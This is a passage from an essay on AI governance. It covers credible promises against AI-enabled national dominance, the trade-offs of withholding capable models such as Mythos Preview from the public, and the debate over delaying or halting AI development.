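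A promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. A president could make it publicly, for example, and risk humiliation by going back on it. But suppose an aggressive government expects to gain 100 units of advantage by dominating its rivals and to lose 10 in reputation by breaking its promise. It will make the promise and break it later, so rivals learn almost nothing from it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that governments change, and that a sincere president cannot guarantee that a successor will keep the promise, since the successor may be tempted by power no leader has had before.

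Stronger guarantees would make the attack difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest discuss rules that require a model to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents a model from having certain abilities. Some of these ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A rival would also have to inspect these safeguards, and an inspection thorough enough to reassure it might reveal secrets.

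The promise may not have to be perfect, however. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such dominance is possible, a 50% chance that America will achieve it first, and a 40% chance that America would then use it. The combined risk is 10%. If better guarantees halve the last figure, the risk falls to 5%, which could be enough to make a preventive war look like the worse gamble. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance is worth having.

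### What restraint gives up

Withholding a model also withholds its benefits. While only a few dozen organisations had Mythos Preview, everyone else had to defend their software with weaker tools. Those tools were still useful. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model, while the restricted model had led to only 75 repairs of serious flaws in open-source projects. The comparison favours the public model, because the companies were fixing their own code and the flaws may have been less serious, but it is still a fair argument for giving defenders good tools widely and early.

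Safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. Fable 5 initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold, but researchers outside the trusted group lost that help because others might misuse it.

One argument against withholding AI capabilities is that rival countries will not wait. Anthropic made this argument while announcing its own restraint, writing that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro partly supports it, because an American company that had held back for another five months would have faced a Chinese competitor with no such limits. But a developer can keep improving a model it withholds from the public, so the argument counts against halting development much more than against delaying a release.

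People would lose far more from a halt lasting decades than from a nine-week delay, possibly including medicines that many people now alive will need. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expects secret programmes to continue regardless, could reasonably oppose one.
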